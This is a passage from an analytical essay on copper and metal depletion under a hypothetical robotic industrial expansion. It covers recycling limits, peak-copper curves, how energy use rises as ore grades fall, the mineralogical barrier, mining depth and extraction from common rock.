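In one of Grosse's examples, consumption grows 2% a year, goods last seven years and recyclers recover 80% of the metal. Recycling then delays depletion by at most 60 years. For steel, with 3.5% growth, a 17-year life and 62% recovery, the delay is about 12 years. For China, Grosse assumed 80% recovery and found a delay of about six months at 15% growth and seven weeks at 22%, the rate at which Chinese steel output was growing in the mid-2000s. If consumption doubles every year and goods still last 17 years, the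 same formula gives a delay of under five minutes.

Building machines that wear out quickly would save metal only if it let engineers make them much lighter. With perfect recycling, mines have to supply *rS* tonnes a year whatever the machines' lifetime, because the metal in use grows by that amount. If the stock doubled every year, one-year machines would need twice as much metal as very long-lived ones, but scrap would provide half of it. With imperfect recycling, short-lived machines would need more mining than long-lived ones. If recyclers recovered only 43% of the copper, as in 2020, one-year machines would need over 50% more mined copper.

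### Why growth would bend before it stopped

Bartlett points out that the depletion formula describes consumption that grows at a constant rate until the last tonne is gone and then drops abruptly to zero. No real metal industry would behave like that. The formula is more useful for setting an upper limit, year *T*, on how long production from a fixed stock can keep growing at rate *r*. Growth has to slow before then.

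Prices are one reason for the slowdown. Meinert and colleagues expect people to respond to higher prices much as Simon described, so they reject the common picture of an economy that grows at full speed until it collapses. In a robotic economy, the equivalent of a higher price would be needing more machines and energy to extract each new tonne. Mining would take up a growing share of industry, leaving less to build everything else, until a substitute became the better choice. Growth in copper use could therefore slow sharply while the overall economy slowed only a little.

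Another reason is that a mine cannot extract all of a deposit's ore at once. Mining engineers use Taylor's rule to estimate a mine's yearly output from the size of its deposit. In *Estimating an upper limit for primary copper supply*, Northey, Walsh and colleagues (2026) fitted rules of this kind to working mines and applied them to unmined deposits, to estimate how much copper the world could produce if companies mined every known deposit at the same time.

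The 407 copper deposits that had reserves in 2015 could produce an estimated 22 to 27 million tonnes a year, about what mines already produce. All 2,296 deposits with resource estimates could produce an estimated 59 to 69 million tonnes a year. If production doubled every year, it would pass 69 million tonnes a year in about 19 months, when most of the known copper would still be in the ground.

That limit reflects how companies have chosen to build mines, which Taylor's rule summarises, rather than a law of geology. A company that expects stable demand has little reason to pay for a plant that would empty its deposit in three years. If robots made equipment cheap, companies would have reason to build larger plants and exhaust their mines sooner. But with any fixed ratio between a mine's size and its output, total production flattens as unopened deposits become scarce, then falls as mines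 close one by one.

### Peak-copper curves

Studies of "peak copper" estimate when that flattening will occur. Most use a version of the method that the geologist M. King Hubbert applied to American oil in 1956. According to *Applicability of Hubbert model to global mining industry* (2022), US oil production was then doubling every nine years. Hubbert predicted that it would peak and decline, and conventional production followed his curve closely until the mid-2000s.

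His model is the logistic curve, which biologists also use for populations that outgrow their food supply. Let *C* be the total amount mined so far and *U* the total that anyone will ever mine, usually called the "ultimate". Yearly production is then

*aC*(1 − *C*/*U*)

where *a* is a constant. While *C* is small, production grows exponentially at a rate close to *a*. The term in brackets shrinks as the stock runs down, so growth slows, production peaks when mines have extracted half of the ultimate, and the decline mirrors the rise.

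To estimate *U*, analysts divide each year's production by cumulative production and plot the result against cumulative production. If the logistic model is right, the points lie on a straight line that slopes down to zero at *U*. The method needs no geological data, but it can be unreliable, as the example of copper shows.

Laherrère (2010), in *Copper Peak*, found that data for 1975 to 1995 implied total copper production, past and future, of 1.0 billion tonnes, while data from 2000 onwards implied 1.6 billion. He expected production to peak around 2020. Cathles (2024), in *Copper Mining and Vehicle Electrification*, fitted the same kind of line to data for 2000 to 2022. With about a dozen more years of data, the line reached zero at 6.6 billion tonnes, roughly four times Laherrère's higher figure. Production would then peak at 48.7 million tonnes a year in 2086.

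The fit is unstable because growth early in a logistic curve looks almost the same whether the ceiling is near or far away. Mines have extracted less than a billion tonnes, so a line that ends at 6.6 billion extends far beyond the data, and a slight change in its slope moves the end by billions of tonnes. Cathles's estimate happens to be close to what geologists expect from identified and undiscovered deposits, but the fit alone gives little reason to trust it.

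Other studies choose the ultimate from geological data instead.

| Study | Ultimate (billion tonnes) | Estimated peak |
|---|---|---|
| Laherrère | 1.2 to 1.6 | about 2020 |
| Sverdrup, Ragnarsdottir and Koca (2014), in *On modelling the global copper mining rates, market supply, copper price* | 2.8 | 2031 to 2042, most likely 2034 |
| Cathles | 6.6 | 2086 |

Production has risen by about a tenth since 2020, contrary to Laherrère's forecast. Sverdrup and colleagues used several methods, including a simulation of mining, prices and recycling, and the resulting peak dates agree. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the ultimate recoverable total of 2.8 billion tonnes is only half of the 5.6 billion that USGS geologists count as mined, identified or undiscovered.

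Meinert and colleagues reject the idea that depletion will cause a peak in copper production before 2040. They put identified copper at 2.1 billion tonnes, about twice what they expect mines to produce between 2012 and 2050. Like Binder's figure, that total includes past production. Subtracting it would leave between one and a half times and twice the expected production, which still supports their conclusion, but by a smaller margin.

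More detailed models also give later peaks. Northey, Mohr and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling future copper ore grade decline*, simulated copper production by country and deposit type. *Resource depletion scenarios* summarises their result: production would grow for at least twenty more years, then depend on new discoveries. Production eventually peaked in every scenario because the model's stock was finite. Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines combined peak models with estimates of extraction costs, and Ames Lab's *Reconciling diverging views on mineral depletion* reports that this made the copper peak later.

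All these curves assume that the stock available to miners stays fixed or grows only in ways the analyst has allowed for. Hubbert's oil forecast failed when drilling companies learned to extract oil from shale, which his estimate of total recoverable oil did not include. Cathles accepts this criticism and treats the copper curve as a baseline for mining present types of deposit with present methods. Deep mines or sea-floor mining would make that curve obsolete.

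A robotic industrial expansion would break another assumption, that future demand will grow roughly as it has in the past. The constant *a* in Cathles's fit is about 0.03 per year, at which cumulative mine production takes about 150 years to rise from a tenth of its ultimate total to nine-tenths. With *a* at 0.69, the same rise takes just over six years. Growth in production would still slow before production fell, but an industry that needed several years to redesign its motors and cables around another metal would have to start while copper production was still growing at nearly its full rate.

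## How costs rise as ore grades fall

As mines use up their better ore, they turn to poorer ore, which takes more digging, machinery and energy for each tonne of metal. The depletion formula leaves out this increase because it assumes every tonne of copper is equally hard to get. The size of the increase depends on which steps of copper production handle rock and which handle metal.

### From rock to metal

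In an open-pit mine, machines drill and blast the rock, then load it onto trucks that climb out of the pit. The mine also has to remove the waste rock that covers the ore. Rötzer and Schmidt (2020), in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, report that this can reach 10 tonnes or more per tonne of ore, compared with about 0.1 tonnes in underground mines. Crushers break up the ore, and mills grind it to a powder fine enough to free the grains of copper mineral. In flotation, the plant stirs the powder into water with chemicals that make the copper minerals stick to air bubbles, then skims off the froth. The dried froth, known as concentrate, is 20% to 30% copper. A smelter melts it and removes the sulphur, and a refinery purifies the metal with an electric current.

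Every step up to flotation handles the whole ore, so if the grade halves, the mine has to blast, haul, crush and grind twice as much ore for the same amount of copper. But rich and poor ores yield similar concentrate, so the energy needed to smelt each tonne of copper barely changes. Marsden measured energy use in 2008 at eight mines run by the American company Freeport-McMoRan. *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) lists his results, given here in megajoules per kilogram of copper.

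| Step | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Grinding | 6.4–10.6 | 11.9–21.1 | 23.9–42.2 |
| Flotation, regrinding and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Refining | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Total | 32.8–37.0 | 48.7–57.9 | 80.2–98.5 |

Between 1% ore and 0.25% ore, the energy for handling rock quadruples, while the total rises about two and a half times.

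The same pattern fits a short formula. If *k* is the energy needed to mine and mill a tonne of ore, *G* the grade, *R* the share of copper the plant recovers and *F* the energy for smelting and refining a tonne of metal, then a tonne of copper takes

*F* + *k*/(*GR*)

Rötzer and Schmidt estimate *k* at about 0.3 gigajoules and *F* at 16 gigajoules, including the energy used to generate electricity and make supplies such as explosives. If about four-fifths of the copper is recovered, the formula gives 69 gigajoules per tonne at a grade of 0.7% and 90 at 0.5%, almost exactly matching their full model. At 0.35% it gives 122, so halving the grade from 0.7% doubles the energy for mining and milling and raises total energy by 77%.

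That is the reason for the common rule that mining cost varies as 1/grade. The rule assumes that every tonne of ore costs the same to process, but poor ore often costs more. Its copper minerals tend to come in smaller grains, so mills have to grind it more finely. Rötzer and Schmidt estimate that halving the particle size would add 8% to the total energy needed to produce a tonne of copper, and reducing it to a tenth would add about 35%. Poor ore can also lie deeper or under more waste rock.

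Leaching avoids the mill. Operators pile up crushed ore, trickle acid through it and recover the copper from the liquid. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found no significant effect of grade on energy use at mines that only leach. This is surprising because those mines still have to dig and haul the rock, but the study's 27 readings from surface mines may have been too few to reveal the effect. Leaching works mainly on ores that have weathered near the surface. About 85% of copper comes from concentrate, which is made by milling, according to AT Mineral Processing's *Energy intensity in copper and gold mining*, so the 1/grade rule covers most of the industry.

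### How steep the curve is

Researchers who have fitted curves to real data disagree about how fast energy use rises as ore grade falls. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

Fizaine and Court (2015), in *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion*, compared 34 metals, using one ore grade for each and one figure for the energy needed to produce a tonne. Energy per tonne was roughly proportional to ore grade to the power −0.60 (95% confidence interval −0.42 to −0.78). On that curve, halving the grade raises the energy per tonne by about half.

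The curve is shallow partly because it includes smelting, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out. It also compares different metals rather than rich and poor ores of one metal, so some of the differences in energy have nothing to do with depletion. Aluminium takes about 212 gigajoules per tonne and steel about 23, although both come from rich ores, because aluminium is much harder to separate from oxygen. For copper alone, Fizaine and Court plot earlier estimates by Norgate and Jahanshahi that give an exponent of −0.86, so halving the grade raises energy use by about 80%, close to what the formula above predicts.

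Koppelaar and Koppelaar found that energy use rises much more steeply as grades fall. They collected 191 yearly readings from the reports of 28 copper operations between 2003 and 2015, subtracted the energy spent on smelting and on by-products such as gold, and tested seven equations. In the best equation, the logarithm of energy use rises with depth and with 1/grade. For a surface mine 300 metres deep, it gives 52 megajoules per kilogram of copper at a grade of 0.5%, 95 at 0.4% and 255 at 0.3%. If energy use were simply proportional to 1/grade, it would rise from 52 to only 87 over the same range.

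The steep end of that curve is hard to believe. At a grade of 0.25%, it gives about 560 megajoules, or 157 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram of copper. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost more than the copper sells for. The highest energy use at any surface mine that only produced concentrate was 87 megajoules per kilogram, at Bingham Canyon in Utah, which is 900 metres deep and had ore of 0.56%. The curve rises so steeply at low grades because the study took logarithms of the data, which did not otherwise meet the requirements of its statistical tests. Yet the Aitik mine in northern Sweden works ore of about 0.25%, and *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) lists it among the mines with the lowest greenhouse gas emissions per tonne of copper. The study is good evidence that energy use rises somewhat faster than 1/grade near today's average grades,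 but weaker evidence about much lower grades.

In *Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining*, Calvo, Mudd and colleagues (2016) found that the average grade at the copper mines they followed fell by about 25% in ten years, while total energy use rose by 46%. Binder quotes both figures, describing them as results for Chilean mines from 2003 to 2013, but leaves out that copper output also rose by 30%. Energy use per tonne of copper therefore rose by only about 12%, well below the 33% expected if it had risen in proportion to the ore handled.

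Following the same mines over time can also exaggerate how fast the world's ore is getting poorer. Companies often process a mine's best ore early to recover their investment sooner, and new mines start again with better ore. The International Copper Association cites Highland Valley in Canada, where the grade of processed ore dropped from 0.47% in 1988 to 0.30% in 2012.

All these studies measured energy, but a robotic industrial expansion depends at least as much on how many machines and buildings a mine needs. Energy made up 20% of site operating costs at Freeport-McMoRan's mines in 2016, according to the consultancy AME Group. Rötzer and Schmidt leave trucks and plant out of their model. A mill handling twice the rock presumably needs about twice the equipment, but larger trucks and mills usually cost less per tonne of capacity, so capital costs might rise more slowly than 1/grade.

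Many factors besides ore grade affect the construction costs of current mines, so these costs cannot show how much falling grades alone raise them. S&P Global (2025) reports that new copper projects in Latin America cost between $10,566 and $37,553 per tonne of yearly output, averaging $19,049. The average in the United States and Canada is $28,910, which it attributes to remote sites, strict environmental rules and complex processing. The most expensive Latin American project costs 3.6 times as much per tonne as the cheapest. Under the 1/grade rule, the ore grade would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.14% to raise costs that much.

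### Binder's estimate for copper

Binder uses the 1/grade rule to estimate how much the capital intensity of copper mining would rise in a larger economy. He puts the copper now in use at 800 million tonnes, so an economy *n* times as large as today's would need another 800(*n* − 1) million tonnes. He estimates how poor the ore would be by then from cumulative grade-tonnage curves, which show how much copper lies in ore above each grade. Gerst built such curves in 2008 for 1.78 billion tonnes of mineable copper in four types of deposit.

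Binder then divides today's average grade, 0.5%, by the grade of the last tonne mined. The fourth column below shows his results. The last two columns show how much energy use would rise under the two fitted curves.

| Size of economy | New copper needed (billion tonnes) | Grade of last tonne | Binder's 1/grade rule | 34-metal curve | Koppelaar surface-mine curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.35 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
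| 5 times | 3.2 | 0.25% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 10 times | 7.2 | 0.15% | 3.3 | 2.1 | 260 |

Binder's rule lies between the other two, but much closer to the lower one. That position is probably right, given what mines such as Aitik achieve. At least one other part of the estimate is weaker than the exponent.

A bigger weakness is that the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Only the first row needs less copper than Gerst's curves cover, and the last needs more than the 5.0 billion tonnes that USGS counts as identified or undiscovered. Binder says that cumulative extraction would exceed 5 billion tonnes at ten times today's economy, but his own rule gives 8 billion. He also puts the practical floor for milling and flotation at about 0.2% copper, above the 0.15% in the last row, and warns that the extrapolation probably breaks down there. The factor of 3.3 is therefore little more than a guess.

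Binder also compares the poorest ore in a future economy with today's average ore. Some mines already work ore with 0.25% to 0.30% copper, so the poorest ore being mined would not get worse as quickly as his factors suggest. Philibert and Arndt expect the average grade to fall only from 0.58% to 0.53% by 2050 if yearly copper demand doubles. Mines would extract roughly 800 million tonnes of copper in that time, about as much as Binder's first doubling needs. Both estimates could be right, since an average of 0.53% can include some ore at 0.37%. But the machinery the whole industry needs depends on the average grade, and on that basis the first doubling would raise capital intensity by about 10% instead of 35%.

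Rapid growth could push the figure back up, because Philibert and Arndt's estimate allows 25 years to find and open the better deposits. An economy that doubled in a year would have to mine deposits that were already known. In 2014, Northey and colleagues put the average grade of known copper resources at about 0.49%. Even mining all of those resources at once would cost only about 20% more per tonne of copper than mining ore with a grade of 0.58%.

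Binder's calculation does not include depth. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found that mines use about 7% more electricity for every 100 metres of depth, so going 500 metres deeper would take about 40% more. That is less than the increase from halving the grade, so rich deposits further down could be a better choice than poor ones at the surface, if they could be found. Rötzer and Schmidt calculate the combined effect of grade and depth. With ore of 0.5%, an average mine depth of 750 metres and three tonnes of waste per tonne of ore, copper would take 97 gigajoules per tonne, compared with 89 if only the grade changed.

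### Why poorer ore has not made copper dearer

Copper became cheaper over the twentieth century, even though average ore grades fell from about 2% to 0.8%. If cost followed 1/grade, copper would be several times as expensive as in 1900. According to the price history in Koppelaar and Koppelaar, a tonne cost about $8,000 in 2013 dollars at the start of the century. The price fell to $4,200 by the early 1920s, as flotation spread and mines grew, then climbed to $6,800 in the mid-1970s and dropped to $2,350 in 1999.

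Philibert and Arndt put the price of copper at $8,000 to $11,000 a tonne in 2025, roughly double its price in the 1990s after adjusting for inflation. In 1900, copper cost about $11,000 a tonne in today's money. It therefore costs about the same now as in 1900, or somewhat less, although the ore is less than a third as rich.

Energy use shows a similar pattern. Rötzer and Schmidt modelled world copper production in three periods, using each period's methods, mine depths and power stations.

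| Period | Average grade | Energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 1.7% | 70 gigajoules |
| 1970s | 1.3% | 53 gigajoules |
| 2010s | 0.7% | 69 gigajoules |

Ore of 0.7% would have taken around 130 gigajoules per tonne with 1930s methods, so better technology roughly halved the energy needed. Much of the improvement came from replacing underground mines with open pits and from more efficient power stations. Flash smelting, which spread from the late 1970s, also helped cut the energy for smelting and refining from 28 gigajoules per tonne to 16.

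Some of these gains will be hard to repeat. Open pits already supply about 90% of copper ore, and more efficient smelters don't reduce the amount of rock that mines must move. The energy used to mine a tonne of ore rose by 62% between the 1970s and the 2010s, as pits became deeper and companies removed more waste. Rötzer and Schmidt calculate that producing copper from ore with a grade below 0.32% would take more energy under present conditions than under those of the 1970s. The market-analysis firm CRU expects the cost of running concentrators to rise worldwide. In *Chilean copper competitiveness*, it expects costs to rise faster in Chile than worldwide, partly because mines there will use more energy.

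Grinding leaves more room for improvement. Crushing and grinding take about 37% of the energy used in mining. Philibert and Arndt describe a method that shatters rock with short electric pulses and might reduce the electricity needed by up to 80%. If it worked that well everywhere, it would save about 30% of mining energy, enough to offset a fall in ore grade from 0.5% to 0.35%. That is a slightly larger fall than Binder expects from the first doubling of the economy.

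Cheaper methods are also one reason grades fell. When costs drop, companies mine rock that used to be waste, and the average grade goes down even if no rich deposit has run out. Leaching lowered grades this way in the late twentieth century, when companies began to recover copper from old waste. Low-grade deposits also tend to support larger mines, with lower costs per tonne of rock. Crowson found that between 1975 and 2000, mines with poorer ore were generally bigger. A falling average grade is therefore weak evidence of depletion.

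For the same reason, the long record of steady prices is weaker evidence about a fast expansion than it seems. Companies mostly moved to poor ore once they had a cheap way to process it, but a robotic industrial expansion might have to use poor ore before a cheap method had been found. Technology took about eighty years to halve the energy needed at a given ore grade, while an economy that doubled every year would reach five times its present size in a little over two years. As with the Simon–Ehrlich bet, the record cannot show how much faster AI might find better methods.

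### The mineralogical barrier

Mills and flotation work because copper in ore forms grains of its own minerals, such as chalcopyrite, a compound of copper, iron and sulphur. In 1976 the Yale geologist Brian Skinner argued that this stops being true below a certain grade, which he called the mineralogical barrier. In rock with very little copper, most of the copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary minerals, where they replace atoms such as iron or magnesium. Finer grinding cannot free them, so a plant would have to break down the crystals with heat or strong chemicals. For copper, the barrier is thought to lie at a grade of around 0.1%.

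Binder cites an estimate that the energy required jumps by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at that point. A rough calculation shows why the jump could be so large. When ore contains 0.1% copper, flotation cheaply discards nearly all the rock, and the smelter receives a little over three tonnes of concentrate for every tonne of copper. Without flotation, the chemical plant would have to treat at least 1,000 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper, about 300 times as much. The exact factor would depend on the process, and the estimate is untested in practice because no commercial mine gets its copper this way.

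Above the barrier, the 1/grade rule limits how expensive copper can become. Going from 0.5% ore to 0.1% ore multiplies the cost of mining and milling by five, or somewhat more if the ore needs finer grinding. If flotation stops being practical at 0.2%, as Binder believes, the cost rises only two and a half times before reaching the barrier. So the cost of copper would rise fairly gently until ore above the barrier ran out, then very steeply.

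How long it lasts depends on whether Skinner was right about a further point, which geologists dispute. He proposed that the copper in the crust, sorted by grade, forms two separate peaks with very little copper between them. The huge peak is common rock, which contains a few thousandths of one per cent copper, and the tiny one is ore deposits. If he was right, miners moving to lower grades would at first find more copper at each step, then less and less as they approached the barrier.

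Others expect a single peak. The geochemist Louis Ahrens argued in the 1950s that the concentrations of many elements in rock follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Deffeyes and MacGregor applied the idea to uranium in 1980 and estimated that each tenfold drop in grade would make about 300 times as much uranium available. If copper behaved similarly, the amount in the ground would keep growing as grades fell to that of common rock.

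The two views differ over how much rock contains between 0.01% and 0.1% copper, and data for that range are poor. Mining companies measure ore they might sell, and geochemists analyse samples of common rock, so few people have had reason to measure the grades in between. The lack of records could therefore reflect a lack of sampling rather than a lack of such rock. Gerst's curves cannot settle the question either, because they cover only mineable copper.

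The way deposits form gives some support to both sides. Copper ores form through unusual processes, such as hot fluids collecting the metal from a large volume of rock and depositing it in a small one. There is no reason to expect intermediate amounts of copper in rock that those fluids never reached, which favours two peaks. But many porphyry deposits fade gradually into the surrounding rock, so some material of intermediate grade must exist, though it is unclear how much.

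The barrier would remain even with a single peak, because copper atoms locked inside other minerals are hard to extract however much of that rock there is. But a single peak would mean more ore with grades between 0.25% and 0.1%, where present methods might still work. Binder's figure for an economy ten times as large as today's depends on miners finding billions of tonnes in that range. If Skinner was right about the two peaks, that ore might not exist, and copper mining would reach the barrier sooner.

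Skinner's barrier applies to scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc, tin and gold, but not to iron, aluminium, magnesium and titanium, which are common enough to form their own minerals in ordinary rock. Iron ores also vary much less in grade, from about 30% to 65%. Binder estimates that a tenfold larger economy would raise the capital intensity of iron mining by at most 40%.

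## How much of the Earth's crust machines could mine

Ore deposits hold only a small part of the metal in the Earth's crust. Most of the copper, and nearly all the gold, is spread thinly through common rock such as granite and basalt. Machines could reach an enormous amount of that rock, but they would need far more energy to extract scarce metals from it than from ore.

### The metal in the top kilometre

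Land covers about 149 million square kilometres. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, its top kilometre weighs about 4 × 10^17 tonnes. The standard estimate of the crust's composition, by the geochemists Roberta Rudnick and Shan Gao (2003), is that the upper crust contains 28 parts per million copper and 3.9% iron. At those concentrations, the top kilometre of land contains about 1.1 × 10^13 tonnes of copper and 1.6 × 10^16 tonnes of iron. Using their figure for the whole continental crust, 5.2% iron, would raise the iron to 2.1 × 10^16 tonnes.

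That is about 2,200 times as much copper as the 5.0 billion tonnes in identified and undiscovered deposits. If 800 million tonnes are now in use, that much copper could double the stock almost 14 times, while the deposits could double it fewer than three times.

Very little of this copper is in a form that today's mines could use. Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, estimated that ore minerals contain 0.001% to 0.01% of the crust's supply of any scarce metal. For copper in the whole continental crust, that is 6 to 60 billion tonnes. Kesler and Wilkinson's later estimate of 300 billion tonnes is five times the top of this range, but still only 0.05% of the crust's copper.

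Skinner also doubted that deposits are equally common at every depth. Many form where hot water circulates through rock, mostly in the top two to five kilometres. Machines that dug deeper would therefore find less and less ore, although they would never run out of common rock.

### How deep machines could dig

The deepest mine in the world, the Mponeng gold mine in South Africa, goes down about four kilometres. The deepest open pit is the Bingham Canyon copper mine, with published depths ranging from 0.9 to 1.2 kilometres. The Kola borehole in north-western Russia went much deeper, reaching 12.3 kilometres in 1989, but it is only 23 centimetres wide. All the rock from a hole that size would contain about 40 kilograms of copper.

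Robots would ease the heat limit on mining depth more than any other limit. Rock typically gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth. At the Mponeng mine it reaches about 66°C, even though the crust there is unusually cool, and the operators send ice underground so that people can work. Robots would not need breathable air or a comfortable temperature, but ordinary industrial electronics can run only at up to about 85°C, and the instruments in oil drills at up to about 175°C. Typical crust reaches those temperatures at depths of about three and six kilometres, below which the machines would need refrigeration too.

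Rock pressure affects machines as much as people. It rises by about 26 megapascals per kilometre of depth, so at four kilometres it is over 100. The pressure in the wall of a round tunnel is about twice that in the undisturbed rock around it, so at this depth it exceeds 200 megapascals, roughly the level at which strong granite breaks. Tunnel walls can then fail suddenly and throw rock into the opening, which miners call a rock burst. An owner might accept losing some robots to rock bursts, but not losing the tunnel. Filling old workings and leaving pillars of rock in place both help, but filling slows mining and pillars leave ore behind.

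Hoisting is less of an obstacle. A steel rope has to carry its own weight, so a single lift is practical only to about three kilometres, and deeper mines hoist in stages. Raising a tonne of rock by one kilometre takes 2.7 kilowatt-hours before losses, compared with about 20 to grind it. Pumping out water takes the same energy per tonne as hoisting rock, so a mine in wet ground that pumps several tonnes of water for every tonne of rock uses several times as much energy for pumping as for hoisting.

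Open pits have a different problem, because steep walls collapse. If the walls slope at 45 degrees, a pit that narrows to a point has a surface radius equal to its depth, so doubling the depth means digging out eight times as much rock. This adds a lot of work when the ore is a small body surrounded by waste, but hardly matters when all the rock is worth processing. Sloping walls would reduce the volume of a pit 100 kilometres across and one kilometre deep by only about 2%.

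Another way to mine deeper is to pump out a liquid that carries the metal, without digging out the rock. Uranium mines already do this by dissolving the metal underground. *Mining the brine* (Hogg and Blundy, 2022) proposes tapping the hot, salty, metal-bearing fluids beneath volcanoes. White Island in New Zealand releases about 100 tonnes of copper a year into the air, and Hogg and Blundy believe the brines below such volcanoes hold far more. These brines could be a useful source of metal near some volcanoes, but pumping would not open up the deep crust in general, because liquid cannot move easily through solid granite.

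### The share within reach

How much of the crust machines could reach depends more on how much land people would give up than on how deep the machines could dig. The continental crust weighs about 2.2 × 10^19 tonnes. The table below compares four assumptions. It uses Rudnick and Gao's figure for copper and assumes that processing plants recover all of it. The doublings start from 800 million tonnes of copper in use.

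| Rock mined | Share of continental crust | Copper in it (billion tonnes) | Doublings of copper in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of ice-free land, to 200 metres | 0.003% | 20 | 4.7 |
| 10% of ice-free land, to 1 kilometre | 0.16% | 1,000 | 10.3 |
| All land, to 1 kilometre | 1.8% | 11,000 | 13.8 |
| All ice-free land, to 5 kilometres, leaving half as pillars | 4% | 25,000 | 14.9 |

The last row is close to the physical limit for mining methods like today's. Reaching it would mean hollowing out every continent, and would allow only one more doubling than the row above. The second row is a more reasonable upper estimate for an Earth that people still live on. Even that much mining would turn an area larger than Canada into pits a kilometre deep.

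By this measure, an economy that doubled every year on present designs could find enough copper on Earth for about a decade, but extracting it from the rock would be much harder than finding it.

### Copper from common rock

Producing a tonne of copper from rock that contains 28 parts per million of it would take about 36,000 tonnes of rock, compared with about 200 tonnes of ore today. Matching the present output of 23 million tonnes a year would take about 820 billion tonnes of this rock annually. The world now extracts roughly 100 billion tonnes of all materials a year, including crops, fuels, sand and gravel.

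If grinding takes 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne, this much rock would need about 1.9 terawatts of electricity, more than half of what the world now generates. Freeing the copper atoms from the crystals that hold them would take additional energy.

Skinner based his estimate of the energy for this on aluminium, the one metal whose recovery from silicates engineers had studied in detail. Smelters make aluminium from an oxide called alumina, and producing alumina from clay takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram of aluminium. Much of the copper in common rock is in a dark mica called biotite, which resembles clay. He therefore assumed that a tonne of biotite would take as much energy to process as a tonne of clay. He also assumed that biotite made up a third of the rock and held all its copper. The table converts his results to gigajoules per tonne of copper, and its last row extends his calculation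 to average rock.

| Copper in the rock | As sulphide minerals | Inside biotite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 123 | 852 |
| 0.1% | 584 | 5,680 |
| 0.01% | 5,430 | 56,400 |
| 0.0028% (average rock) | | about 200,000 |

At a grade of 0.1%, extracting metal from biotite takes about ten times as much energy as extracting it from sulphide ore. Average rock has a grade 36 times lower still, which brings the full increase to about 340 times. Binder's range of 100 to 1,000 times is therefore reasonable for a move from the poorest ore to common rock, but by Skinner's figures most of the increase comes from the lower grade.

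At 200,000 gigajoules per tonne, producing copper at today's rate would take about 147 terawatts, seven times the world's present energy use. Doubling the copper in use would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 250 years. Skinner called his curve for silicates optimistic because it assumed maximum efficiency. But he also took the energy use from a 1970s process designed for a different metal, and nobody has tried to develop one for copper that uses little energy. The energy needed for grinding alone sets a firmer minimum of about 2,600 gigajoules per tonne, about twenty times his figure for ordinary copper ore.

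The chemist Ugo Bardi imagined a machine that separates rock into all its elements. Bountiful Energy (2017), a blog, quotes his assumption of 10 megajoules per kilogram of rock, which gives 400,000 gigajoules per tonne of copper, twice the figure extrapolated from Skinner. Bountiful Energy argues that the machine would also produce iron, aluminium and materials for glass, so other mines could close and save their energy. It adds that such machines could do only part of all mining, because otherwise they would produce more of the common elements than anyone wanted.

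That condition is very strict. The machines could provide only about 5% of today's copper supply if they made no more iron than the world now mines, and about 0.1% if they made no more aluminium than smelters now produce. If they provided more copper than that, most of the separated elements would be waste.

The by-product argument works better for other scarce metals. Rock that yields a tonne of copper also contains about 2.4 tonnes of zinc, 1.7 tonnes of nickel and 0.6 tonnes of cobalt. Mines now produce less of each of these metals per tonne of copper. If one process could recover all four metals, the huge amount of energy needed to produce the world's copper would also produce its zinc, nickel and cobalt.

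Machines could also start with rock that is richer than average. Basalt often contains about three times as much copper as the average for the upper crust. Skinner notes that ordinary geological processes concentrate lead in some rocks to 0.02%, twenty times its crustal abundance, without forming lead minerals. Choosing the best common rock could therefore reduce the digging and chemical processing needed severalfold for copper and perhaps more for lead, though the richest rock would run out first.

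### The metals that common rock holds in percents

Nine elements, including silicon, aluminium, iron and magnesium, make up 99% of the crust by weight. The scarce metals are all in the remaining 1%.

| Metal | Share of upper crust | Rock per tonne of metal (tonnes) | Rock for a year's present output (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 31% | 3 | under 0.1 |
| Aluminium | 8.2% | 12 | 0.9 |
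| Iron | 3.9% | 26 | 41 |
| Magnesium | 1.5% | 67 | under 0.1 |
| Nickel | 47 parts per million | 21,000 | 83 |
| Copper | 28 parts per million | 36,000 | 820 |
| Tin | 2.1 parts per million | 480,000 | 140 |
| Silver | 53 parts per billion | 19 million | 490 |
| Gold | 1.5 parts per billion | 670 million | 2,200 |

A switch to poorer sources would affect aluminium least. Making alumina from clay instead of bauxite takes roughly 75 gigajoules more per tonne of metal, which would add about a third to the 212 gigajoules or so that the whole process now takes. Average rock has only half as much aluminium as the clay in Skinner's example, so it would take more energy.

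Common rock would be a worse source of iron than today's ore, which is much richer. Palacios, Fernandes and Abadias (2019) simulated concentrating iron from common rock and found that it would take considerably more energy than current methods. An expansion would have little reason to try this soon, because iron ore is plentiful and many rocks have grades between those of good ore and average crust.

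Harold Goeller and Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory based an optimistic view of the future on this difference. In *Age of substitutability* (1975), a lecture that became a well-known article in *Science* the following year, they argued that most uses of mercury have substitutes, and that the same is true of most scarce materials. They thought society could eventually live almost entirely on practically unlimited materials, such as iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass, cement and plastics, without a large fall in living standards. They made exceptions for fossil fuels, phosphorus and some trace elements that farming needs, and their argument depended on plentiful, cheap energy.

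Goeller and Weinberg expected people to need less copper, not to extract today's amounts from granite. Whether common metals can replace scarce ones depends on the use, and is a question of engineering rather than of the crust. Ayres, in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, complains that economists have long assumed "basically for convenience" that technology can overcome every barrier. He argues that the real disagreement is much narrower than a choice between unlimited substitution and none.

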